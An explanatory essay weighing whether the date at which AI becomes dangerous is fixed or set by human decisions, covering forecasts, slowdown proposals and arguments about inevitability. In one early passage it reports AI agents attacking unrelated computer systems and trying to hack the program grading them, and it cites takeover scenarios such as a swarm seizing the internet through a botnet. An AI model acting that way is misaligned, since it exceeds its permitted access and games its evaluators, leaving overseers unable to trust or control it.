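# Is the deadline for AI alignment fixed, or do human decisions set it?

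## The argument that alignment must be solved before a deadline

Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers think this work has a deadline. They argue that someone has to learn how to align very capable AI before anyone builds it, because a very capable system with the wrong goals could do damage that nobody could repair. Researchers usually take the date of the deadline from a forecast and plan around it as something outside their control. Critics reply that people decide when such AI arrives, by funding it, building it and permitting it, and can therefore postpone it.

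In 2026 the dispute became practical. In September Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable AI systems, asked the industry to slow down because work on preventing risks needs time to catch up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written later for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much.

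### Basic terms

In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated failed alignment with an AI system given the goal of making humans smile. A weak system does something amusing. A superintelligent one could get more smiles by taking control of the world and sticking electrodes into people's facial muscles. Bostrom called this a cartoon example, but it shows why alignment is difficult. The goal stays the same as the system becomes more capable, and people discover that the goal was wrong only after the system has become superintelligent.

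The capability threshold is the level of ability at which an unaligned system could cause a catastrophe. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The ability to do that would be one example of a capability threshold.

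Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. The economist Li Gan lists three uses for it: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Compute in use for one of these is unavailable for the others. In the numerical scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a company working at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety research.

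Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. In its modest form, a model writes code that filters the training data for later models, which AI companies have had models do for years. In its extreme form, models would build their successors, and those successors would build theirs, with no person intervening in the process or understanding it. Amodei describes this range in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and adds that AI cannot yet do the extreme version but may be able to soon. This matters to the argument for a deadline because each advance shortens the wait for the next.

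The AI Futures Project marks progress along this path with three milestones:

- Automated Coder: an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: an AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

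*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) supplies the wording of the first, and the November update supplies the wording of the other two. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) links them in a sequence. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster. Humans still supply research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results, until a Superhuman AI Researcher has that skill too. AI then improves AI without human researchers. In some of the project's simulations it reaches superintelligence in months, and in others progress stalls until developers get more compute.

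None of the milestones is defined as the capability threshold, but Lifland and colleagues come close to placing it at the second, the Superhuman AI Researcher. They write that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one for recursive self-improvement would leave humanity in an extremely bad position.

### The argument in premises

Two dates carry the argument. The capability date, T_C, is the day on which AI reaches the capability threshold. The alignment date, T_A, is the day on which people know how to align systems at that threshold. The argument then runs:

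1. AI will reach the capability threshold at some date, T_C.
2. Unaligned systems at that level would probably cause a catastrophe.
3. Learning to align such systems takes research time, and the research ends at some date, T_A.
4. T_C is given.

Conclusion: safety depends on bringing T_A forward so that it falls before T_C.

The first premise is a simplification, because the danger probably does not begin on a single day. Gan models it as a monthly chance of catastrophe that rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. T_C would then be a point in a gradual change, perhaps the point where the risk exceeds what people would accept. The argument still holds, but missing the deadline by a month would look more like a month of added risk than a sudden catastrophe.

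The argument's urgency depends heavily on how likely "probably" means in the second premise. Gan uses a 75 percent chance, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, that humans irreversibly lose control of AI during a full-speed run from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The project expects that run to take a year and a half. The 75 percent figure is a judgment by forecasters who are more worried than most, and nobody can measure it. Someone who puts the chance at 2 percent can accept every other premise and feel far less urgency.

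For the third premise, OpenAI gave the clearest account of why the research is hard when it announced a team to align superintelligence. Developers usually align a chatbot by having people rate its answers and training it toward the answers those people prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that this depends on people being able to supervise the system, and that they will not reliably be able to supervise one much smarter than themselves. OpenAI also set a demanding standard for success, under which the problem would count as solved once the evidence convinced the machine learning and safety communities. T_A is the date when a standard of that sort is met, so a method that happens to work but that nobody has good reason to trust does not bring it about. The third premise does not imply that T_A will come soon, or within any period people could plan for.

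### The premise that often goes unstated

The fourth premise is easy to miss because people who use the argument seldom state it. Bostrom's talk is an early example. He described two challenges, making superintelligent AI and making it safe, and feared that somebody would solve the first without the second. He proposed doing the safety work early, so that a way to control such a system would be ready before it was needed. He acknowledged that nobody knew when that would be; the experts he had surveyed gave median dates of 2040 or 2050 for human-level AI. He did not raise the possibility of delaying superintelligent AI until people knew how to make it safe.

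OpenAI's announcement eight years later followed the same pattern with firmer dates. The company wrote that superintelligence could arrive this decade, and it gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning it, using a fifth of the compute it had secured so far. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) interviewed one of the team's two leaders, who named mid-2027 as the target and said he did not think anyone knew what a full solution would look like. The plan therefore had a target for T_A and an estimate for T_C, but no provision for delaying T_C if the research ran late, beyond a footnote in which OpenAI hoped the team's findings would let the community "plan appropriately". This is odd, because OpenAI was one of a handful of companies whose work would help determine T_C. In another post, which Filan quoted in the interview, OpenAI said that a slower takeoff,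 meaning a slower climb from human-level AI to something far beyond it, would be easier to make safe.

Without the fourth premise, the conclusion no longer follows. If, for example, T_C were January 2028 and T_A were January 2031, knowledge of how to align the dangerous systems would come three years too late. Research that made T_A more than three years earlier would put the dates in the right order. So would a delay that made T_C more than three years later, or a combination of the two, with each date moving by a little over eighteen months. The first three premises support only the weaker conclusion that T_A has to come before T_C, and they don't establish which date to move.

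However, delaying T_C may also delay T_A. Leike's plan was for an AI system of roughly human ability to do nearly all of the alignment research, and an early halt to capability research could stop anyone from building that system. Delay helps only to the extent that it postpones T_C more than T_A.

The missing premise matters in practice, as shown by what people do when they accept the first three premises but reject this one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field, had long worked on the technical problem. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI judged the field very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It made its first objective an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands it far better. If T_C were given, the natural response would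 have been to work harder on alignment or to give up.

### Who could move the date

The critics' best point is that the capability threshold is a level of ability, with no date attached. AI reaches it when somebody buys the chips, pays the researchers and runs the training, and a government allows all this. At each step, a person could decline or a law could forbid it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop. The driver can't move the edge but does control when, or whether, the car reaches it.

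Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, made the general case before most people in the field took it seriously. She argued that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than commonly thought. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, though no treaty bans it in every country. She also pointed to a double standard among people worried about AI, who had put enormous effort into alignment despite its difficulty but treated the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason not to try. The forecasts are also more compatible with the critics' view than their headlines suggest. The 2027 date from Lifland and colleagues assumes that nobody slows development substantially, and the same post urges companies and governments to do exactly that.

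Defenders of the fourth premise can grant nearly all of this. Their strongest reply is that no one who would delay AI is able to. An alignment researcher who quits does not change T_C. A company that stops leaves its rivals running, and if only the careful companies stop, the careless ones arrive first. A country faces the same problem. Chips are spread across the world and researchers keep publishing better methods, so within a few years of the leader being able to build a dangerous system, several others will be able to as well. An agreement among the biggest developers would only postpone that moment, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. On this view, Häggström's fog analogy should include many cars, because one driver who slows down does not slow the others. Human decisions together determine T_C, but each person deciding has effectively no control over it.

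Amodei's position falls between the two sides, since he treats T_C as movable within limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what builders and governments choose. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he thinks slowing down is possible, and in his earlier essay he argued that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

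Those limits matter more than whether T_C is strictly fixed. A careful defender need only claim that nobody can move T_C far enough to close the gap to T_A. If alignment is five years late and the longest delay anyone can arrange is six months, faster research must make up the other four and a half years. Lifland accepts most of that reasoning but reaches a different conclusion. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He concludes that the United States should seek an international agreement, because a slowdown by one country would end too soon.

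The disagreement is largely about quantities. One is how much of the pace of AI comes from money and compute that identifiable people control, rather than from ideas that would spread anyway. Another is how many months a given rule or pause would add to T_C, and how many of those months would remain once rivals caught up or developers used the chips they had stockpiled in the meantime. A third is how much a year of safety research would lower the risk. If it would barely do so, a year's delay helps little, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how productive that research is. The answers also depend on who is asking, because two governments acting together may be able to change a date that no single company can.

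## What it means for the deadline to be exogenous

Economists call a quantity exogenous when it comes from outside the situation they are studying. The price of wheat is a standard example. A farmer deciding how much to plant takes the price as given, because one farm's harvest is too small to affect it. But farmers and buyers together produce that price, and a government could raise it by buying enough of the harvest.

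People who treat the capability date as exogenous can mean any of four things:

- Nature fixes the date, as it fixes the arrival of an asteroid, whatever anyone does.
- The date results from human choices, but nobody chose it.
- A particular decision-maker cannot change the date.
- A forecaster holds the date constant for convenience.

The deadline, T_C, is exogenous in the same way that the price of wheat is exogenous to a single farm. Nobody chose that price, no single farmer can change it, and an economist studying one farm holds it constant, even though nature did not fix it.

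Researchers in the field do not think nature fixes the date. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In some questions, respondents imagined that the past decade had had only half as much of some input, such as funding, researchers' effort or the fall in the cost of computing. They thought every input had contributed substantially to progress, whereas halving the funding would not delay an exogenous deadline such as an asteroid's arrival. Their estimates varied widely, and a surplus of extreme answers suggests that some people misread the question.

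Nobody chose the deadline, since it results from thousands of separate decisions by companies and investors. Technological determinists say that those decisions could hardly have gone otherwise. But an outcome that nobody chose may still be easy to change. For example, nobody chooses a traffic jam, but a city can shorten it by charging drivers to enter the center.

Holding the date constant can be sensible. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord considers whether it is too late to write another book about AI. A book needs about five years to have much effect, and he gives a one in five chance that AI will transform the world before then. He therefore cuts the book's expected value by a fifth, which still leaves it worth writing. The calculation works because one more book would have little effect on when AI transforms the world. Somebody deciding whether to campaign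 for a treaty to slow AI down could not calculate this way, because the campaign aims to change the probability that the calculation holds constant.

The argument for a deadline depends on the claim that a particular decision-maker cannot change T_C. If a company cannot change it, that company has to work on T_A. This conclusion does not follow from the fact that nobody chose the date, or from a forecaster's decision to hold the date constant. When a forecaster assumes 2028 to simplify a calculation, readers can easily conclude that nothing can be done about that date.

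### Who can change the date

A small model shows why the answer varies from one decision-maker to another. AI reaches the capability threshold when the first developer gets there, so T_C is the earliest of the developers' own dates:

T_C = min(T_1, T_2, …, T_n)

Suppose, to use invented dates, that the leading American company would reach the threshold in January 2028, a second American company in May, a third in September, and the first Chinese company in January 2029.

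A researcher who resigns from the leading company might delay T_C by a few days, until her employer finds a replacement, so for her T_C is practically fixed. If the third company shuts down, T_C does not move, because two others were going to get there sooner. If the leading company stops, T_C moves to May, a delay equal to its four-month lead. That is enough if T_A would have come three months after the original T_C, but not if it would have come three years after. If the American government stops all three companies, it gains a year. If the American and Chinese governments both stop their companies, T_C is delayed until a developer elsewhere gets there or the agreement breaks down. Together, those two governments can choose the date, within the limits of what they can enforce.

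The model leaves out how rivals react. They might hire the leading company's staff, which would shorten the four months, or they might relax once they no longer fear losing, which would lengthen them. The model also leaves out that the third company, though it cannot postpone T_C, can bring it forward by spending enough to overtake the other two.

The last case is the weak point, because two governments are not a single decision-maker until they have some way of deciding together. Each can truthfully say that it cannot postpone the date by much alone, and this will stay true if they never reach an agreement. Someone who thinks an agreement is impossible will therefore treat T_C as beyond everyone's control. That person disagrees with supporters of a treaty mostly about diplomacy, and better forecasts of AI would not settle the disagreement.

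This is also why people can agree on a forecast but disagree about what to do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that the head of a leading AI company and a funder of research may face different limits on how quickly they can act. If both read a forecast that AI will be dangerous in 2028, the company head can ask whether to build it by then, while the funder mostly has to ask which projects will be finished in time.

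### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

A conditional forecast applies only if its stated assumption holds. The most important current example is the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model run had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4 percent.

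The forecasters extended several trends to estimate when AI could replace the best human AI researchers. The trend in research taste reaches that point in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. The trend in how much of its research and development Anthropic has automated reaches it in late 2027, and the trend in workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up reaches it in mid-2028. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

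These trends describe what companies have been doing, so extending them means predicting that the companies will continue. For most readers, that is a prediction about other people. But when a forecast relies partly on how fast Anthropic automates its research, it partly predicts the decisions of Anthropic's own managers, so they can't treat it as exogenous.

The dates are in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is speeding up but doubts that we can infer much from this about AI surpassing experts at everything else. Progress in other fields may have to wait until someone collects data from them. He also thinks extra compute for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration.

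The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May the institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). It asked about an AI system on sale to the public that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

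The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ in more than the assumption of no slowdown, so the gap between them does not measure that assumption's effect. The institute asked different people about a broader set of abilities, and did so before the METR report came out. Its forecast is also conditional on the system arriving this century, which makes the date earlier. A forecaster who held all the median expert's views would give the system only a 40 percent chance of existing by 2050, half of the 80 percent chance that it arrives this century, and the odds would not become even until the late 2050s. However, the institute did not tell panelists to ignore a deliberate slowdown, so anyone who expected one could give later dates to allow for it.

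The 2023 survey shows how unclear a condition can be. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", then asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave even odds by 2047. When the survey asked, without that instruction, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the answers gave even odds by 2116, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. Respondents may have expected a major disruption to science, but automation may also have seemed further off because they thought through particular jobs first. A world war would presumably count as a major negative disruption, but it is unclear whether a pause negotiated by governments would.

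For narrower tasks, such as writing a hit song, they excluded human choice altogether. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded AI labs could get AI to do it within a year "if they chose to", and told respondents to ignore whether any lab would. This is a reasonable way to ask about technology, but the answers can't be used to predict when a dangerous system will exist, because the system would count as feasible even if a lab that could build it was obeying a law against doing so.

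Ord's own forecast comes closer to an overall date for the capability threshold. He estimates when AI will both be able to take over the world if misaligned and be doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He does not make the forecast conditional on whether there are slowdowns.

A forecast can also move while the date stays where it is. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He changed his mind because he had learned something, not because anyone had brought the technology forward by more than a year in the three months since his previous forecast. Most of the shifts that people cite as proof that the date is movable show only that forecasters were uncertain.

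### From a conditional date to an overall one

Suppose forecasters expect AI to reach the capability threshold in 2028 if nobody slows it down and in 2033 if somebody does, and they give a 30 percent chance of a slowdown. The average date is then 0.7 × 2028 + 0.3 × 2033 = 2029.5, or the middle of 2029. That average is a poor guide to action because AI doesn't reach the threshold in 2029 in either case. Someone who prepared for that year would be too late if there were no slowdown and several years early if there were one.

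Real forecasts spread the chance over many years. In the invented numbers below, the chance still reaches 50 percent by the end of 2028 in one forecast and by the end of 2033 in the other, and the combined forecast uses the same 30 percent chance of a slowdown.

| By the end of | Chance if nobody slows AI | Chance if somebody does | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 5% | 36.5% |
| 2029 | 65% | 10% | 48.5% |
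| 2030 | 75% | 20% | 58.5% |
| 2033 | 90% | 50% | 78% |

A newspaper could accurately report that forecasters give even odds of the deadline arriving by the end of 2028 if there is no slowdown. Allowing for a possible slowdown, the same forecasters would give only a 36.5 percent chance by then, and the odds would become even in early 2030. A reader who missed the condition would place the even-odds date a little over a year too early, and the error would be larger if a slowdown were more likely.

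The right column depends on the reader. A researcher choosing between a two-year and a five-year project should use the overall chance, because she has to take governments' decisions as given. A government that could impose the slowdown should compare the two columns before the overall one, because the 30 percent is partly a prediction of its own behavior. A minister who says that there will probably be no slowdown, and that the country must therefore prepare for 2028, is treating her own decision as if it were outside her control.

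Most people are somewhere between these two. With five years between the two average dates, raising the chance of a slowdown by 10 percentage points delays the average date by six months. A campaigner who raises it by a thousandth of a percentage point delays the average date by about 26 minutes. She would be right to think that she personally can't change when AI arrives, but ten thousand campaigners with the same effect would together delay the average date by six months.

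Few published forecasts give both dates, though many readers need both. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts. A forecast that an event has a 20 percent chance does not help someone who wants to know whether a particular policy would lower it to 10 percent. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how the dates would change under different investment or diplomatic choices.

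### Forecasts that change the date

People act on forecasts, and the date depends on how people act, so publishing a forecast can change the date. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then planned around the trend, and every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. Moore described the law as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

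A forecast that advanced AI will arrive early could speed its arrival. An investor who expects it in 2027 has a reason to put money in now, and a government that expects it then may decide to build it before its rivals do. Some critics say that warnings from safety advocates have already sped up AI development.

The same forecast can also lead people to call for delay. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews how people changed their forecasts after the METR report. Its clearest example of someone calling for delay is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months at the current pace, and he wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. He is predicting what will happen if people carry on, and he hopes they won't. A call for a pause changes T_C only if somebody acts on it.

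If forecasters publish a single date, governments' response can make that date wrong. Suppose governments will pause AI if forecasters predict dangerous systems before 2030, and will otherwise do nothing. If forecasters say 2028, governments pause and the systems arrive in 2033. If forecasters say 2033, governments do nothing and the systems arrive in 2028. Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing both dates with their conditions, 2028 without a pause and 2033 with one. The forecast can then be right whether or not governments pause.

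However, a forecast that assumes no slowdown can still be wrong if it speeds up development. If investors read the 2028 date and invest enough to bring dangerous systems forward to 2027, the forecast is wrong even though its assumption held. Forecasters who want to be accurate therefore have to allow for any race they may encourage.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive, accounts for human choice with two endings that start from roughly the same premises. Developers race ahead in one and slow down in the other. The writers said they were aiming for accuracy and were not recommending either course, though they also hoped to start a discussion about how to steer toward a good future. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

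Many news outlets reported 2027 as a firm prediction anyway. In his Forethought essay, Ord worries that if the year passes without incident, people will dismiss the forecasters and perhaps everyone else who is concerned about AI. The same could happen if governments believed the forecast and delayed AI with a pause, because the year would pass quietly as a result of the warning and the forecasters would look wrong.

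## Whether the arrival of advanced AI is inevitable

Forecasters who assume nobody will deliberately slow AI development leave open whether anyone could. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy, think advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that somebody will inevitably build AI agents that replace human workers, because such agents will be far more useful than tools that only assist people. They think physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop and in what order. In their view, their company can only choose whether to hasten full automation or leave it to others.

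In July 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in the Guardian that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans at all kinds of tasks, is not inevitable. He was responding to a 2019 remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "technology happens because it is possible." Lovely argues that technology comes from deliberate human choices. Powerful forces influence those choices, but he thinks people can shape these forces and have done so before.

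Stated in full, the argument for inevitability has four premises. Advanced AI here means AI at or above the capability threshold.

1. Advanced AI is possible.
2. It would bring great wealth or power to whoever built it.
3. Many companies and governments could build it.
4. If one of them abstains, another will take its place.

Conclusion: somebody will build it.

### Whether it is possible, profitable and within reach

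Hardly anyone in this debate denies that advanced AI is possible. The human brain is a physical object that does what AGI is supposed to do, so the laws of physics evidently allow it. Developers might still be unable to build it. Sharpe (2025), who argues in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* against building AGI until people are confident that it is safe, allows that current methods may reach a limit, or that developers may run out of compute or energy. These obstacles would delay advanced AI, but they would prevent it only if they were permanent, and there is little reason to think they are.

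The premise about wealth and power looks weaker, because owners gain neither from an AI system they can't control. Defenders can reply that a long series of profitable products would come before the dangerous one. A company that profits from each new model has a reason to build the next, and it may not know which one will be dangerous.

Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize founders, gave another reply in a comment on Sharpe's essay. Sharpe had described a coordination problem, in which everyone might privately agree that racing is madness but nobody wants to hold back while others push ahead. Barnett denies that developers face this problem. He argues that a catastrophe would kill engineers and investors along with everyone else, so they already have reason to weigh the risk, and that the benefits of AI would also spread widely. In his view, developers keep going because they think the benefits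 outweigh the risk, and people who want them to stop disagree with them about the facts.

If Barnett is right, advanced AI is less inevitable than his company's essay suggests, because evidence of danger could change developers' minds. But a simple example shows that coordination matters too. Suppose two companies can each build advanced AI. A company that builds it alone gains 6, and two companies that both build it gain 3 each. A catastrophe would cost each company 100, and the risk is the same whether one company builds or both do. Subtracting the expected cost of a catastrophe from the gain gives these invented payoffs for one of the companies:

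| The company | Its rival | Payoff if it puts the risk at 10% | Payoff if it puts the risk at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Abstains | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Abstains | Builds | −10 | −2 |
| Builds | Builds | 3 − 10 = −7 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

A company that puts the risk at 2 percent does better by building, whatever its rival does. A company that puts it at 10 percent does better by building only if it expects its rival to build. Two companies that both put the risk at 10 percent could hold back indefinitely, provided that each trusted the other. But if both think advanced AI is inevitable, both will build it, and each will end up with a payoff of −7 instead of 0. Sharpe says that assuming coordination is impossible is self-fulfilling, which is true of these two companies but not of companies that put the risk at 2 percent, because they would build anyway.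 One such company is enough to make a rival that puts the risk at 10 percent build as well.

In Obsolete's *Sam Altman Would Hate It*, an April 2026 post about his book, Lovely concedes that the AI companies' unprecedented resources are the best reason to think both that they will succeed and that their success is inevitable. However, a project that needs so much money can't have many participants, and governments know who they are. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also replied to Sharpe, points out that the American and Chinese governments could each forbid their own companies to race toward AI that might overthrow those governments, but they would have to believe the risk was serious and make stopping it a priority.

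But the number of possible builders will grow because computing gets cheaper. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then led Google DeepMind's work on frontier safety and governance, made this point in a 2025 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Once computing is cheap enough, he said, any PhD student can run the experiments that lead to a breakthrough. So the premise that many could build advanced AI is doubtful for the next few years but more plausible for later decades.

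### How competition limits choice

The claim that someone else will replace whoever abstains from building advanced AI draws on an old debate about technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society whatever people want. From the 1960s to the 1980s, writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology almost as a force with its own will. A later generation of sociologists, the social constructivists, studied particular inventions closely, found that only people's ideas, interests and decisions had shaped them, and concluded that they could have turned out differently.

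Dafoe tried to reconcile the two views in his doctoral work and in a 2015 paper. He noticed that scholars who study inventions up close tend to conclude that people choose how technology develops, while those who study centuries of history tend to conclude that its course is determined. He told 80,000 Hours that both can be right, and drew an analogy with water. Wind and thrown stones can explain every ripple on a pond, but they don't explain the tides, which follow the moon.

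In Dafoe's theory, military and economic competition drives technological change. When a new technology appears, any group is free to ignore it. But if another group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the first group eventually has to adopt it too or lose resources to the second. Over a long enough period, only the ways of living that compete well survive. People make every decision along the way, but a group that rejects a useful technology may not be able to keep to that decision.

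Competition explains how technologies spread once somebody has them better than it explains why somebody must build the first one. Nobody has an advantage from advanced AI yet, so the pressure to build it comes from the advantage that companies and governments expect. Dafoe accepts that competition often works through expectations. Aircraft designers, for example, test wings in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for planes to crash. But expectations can be mistaken, and a government that came to expect a disaster from advanced AI would feel less pressure to build it first.

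If every group able to build a technology abstains, no competitor is left to punish them for it. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thinks Mechanize's argument fails for this reason. Kulveit grants that humanity is not very coordinated now but objects to the assumption that it never will be. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks it still matters. A determinist can reasonably answer that better coordination may come too late, but someone who says this is no longer claiming that the outcome is certain.

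Some critics treat claims of inevitability mainly as propaganda. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes inevitability as a narrative that makes the present course of AI hard to contest. Mechanize has a commercial interest in the idea that no one is to blame for automating everyone's job, but that does not make its argument false. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) offers a more useful diagnosis. It finds that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly about how technology has changed in the past and will change in future, and only secondarily about AI. That helps explain why better AI models have not ended the dispute.

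### Some day, or by a given date

Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that T_C will come eventually, because none of them contains a date. Establishing a deadline also requires showing that T_C will come by a particular year, such as 2030. Somebody who expects T_A in 2040 has no reason to fear an AI system that arrives in 2060, even if its arrival is inevitable.

The best-known general theory of technological inevitability is what Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that, unless scientific and technological development "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. His reason is that progress in one field makes progress in others easier. Better instruments and a better understanding of nature accumulate until even a neglected technology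 takes only a tiny effort to develop.

The condition about development covers science and technology as a whole, so a collapse of civilization would satisfy it but a ban on AI alone would not. If people banned AI forever and carried on with everything else, the conjecture would be false. Bostrom says it could fail because some capability stays out of reach however long people work on it, or because people could develop the necessary technology but never do. His reasoning still suggests that a permanent ban would get harder to enforce, since each decade of progress in other fields would make advanced AI easier to build in secret.

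A temporary ban is compatible with the conjecture. Bostrom says that research funding decisions can bring a capability sooner, that the results of obtaining all these capabilities may depend on the order in which people develop them, and that people may obtain a capability and never use it. For alignment, the order is what matters. If a treaty moved T_C from 2028 to 2078, the conjecture would remain true and alignment researchers would have fifty more years.

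Barnett and colleagues concede much the same. They say the real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, and anyone who can hasten it can also decline to. Luke Drago, co-founder of another AI startup, replied to them in *Technocalvinism* that people can also steer which technologies come first. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which somebody could have invented before the car. He thinks it is usually hard to choose the order deliberately, because that requires finding two workable paths and predicting where each leads. With alignment, people at least know they want it before advanced AI.

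Another of Dafoe's ideas comes closest to a theory that gives a date. He told 80,000 Hours that a breakthrough in AI seems to have a time window. It can't come before computing is cheap enough, and it is unlikely to come much later, because by then so many people can afford to try. Researchers had important insights about neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, long before computers were fast enough to make good use of them.

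Some technologies were developed long after they became feasible. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, lists several in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). People had been weaving for about five thousand years when somebody introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. People in England didn't pursue mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. These cases show that when a technology arrives depends on how hard people search for it as well as on what is feasible. They are a poor guide to AI, since few people were looking for a flying shuttle and a great many are looking for AGI. Still, a law that made the search for advanced AI smaller, slower or more expensive could delay its arrival. The price of computing also depends partly on human decisions, because it falls when companies invest in better chips.

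### Technologies that people have held back

Maas found far more restraint than one would expect if technologies were inevitable. States have undertaken or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons designed to spread "death dust". Nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed. Maas thinks people overlook such cases because failed arms treaties are more memorable than weapons that nobody built. He has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis.

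Some of these cases probably don't count as evidence against inevitability. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a view of gasoline cars as more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. The abandoned nuclear programs show that competition does not force every country to adopt a powerful weapon, but not that anyone could have postponed the first bomb. This limits their relevance to AI, because T_C depends on whoever develops it first.

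Sharpe discusses several cases in which people stopped something before it became common. The clearest is human reproductive cloning. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of babies, and nearly thirty years later there is no confirmed case. National laws and widespread moral revulsion prevented it. Researchers continued to clone human embryos to obtain stem cells, so they developed much of the capability while respecting the ban on its most controversial use.

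The incentives to clone humans were very different from the incentives to build AI. A cloned baby takes as long to grow up as any other, and no company or army gains much from having one. A country that bans cloning loses almost nothing to a country that allows it, so the competitive pressure Dafoe describes never arises. Cloning shows that people can refuse a technology for decades when few of them want it.

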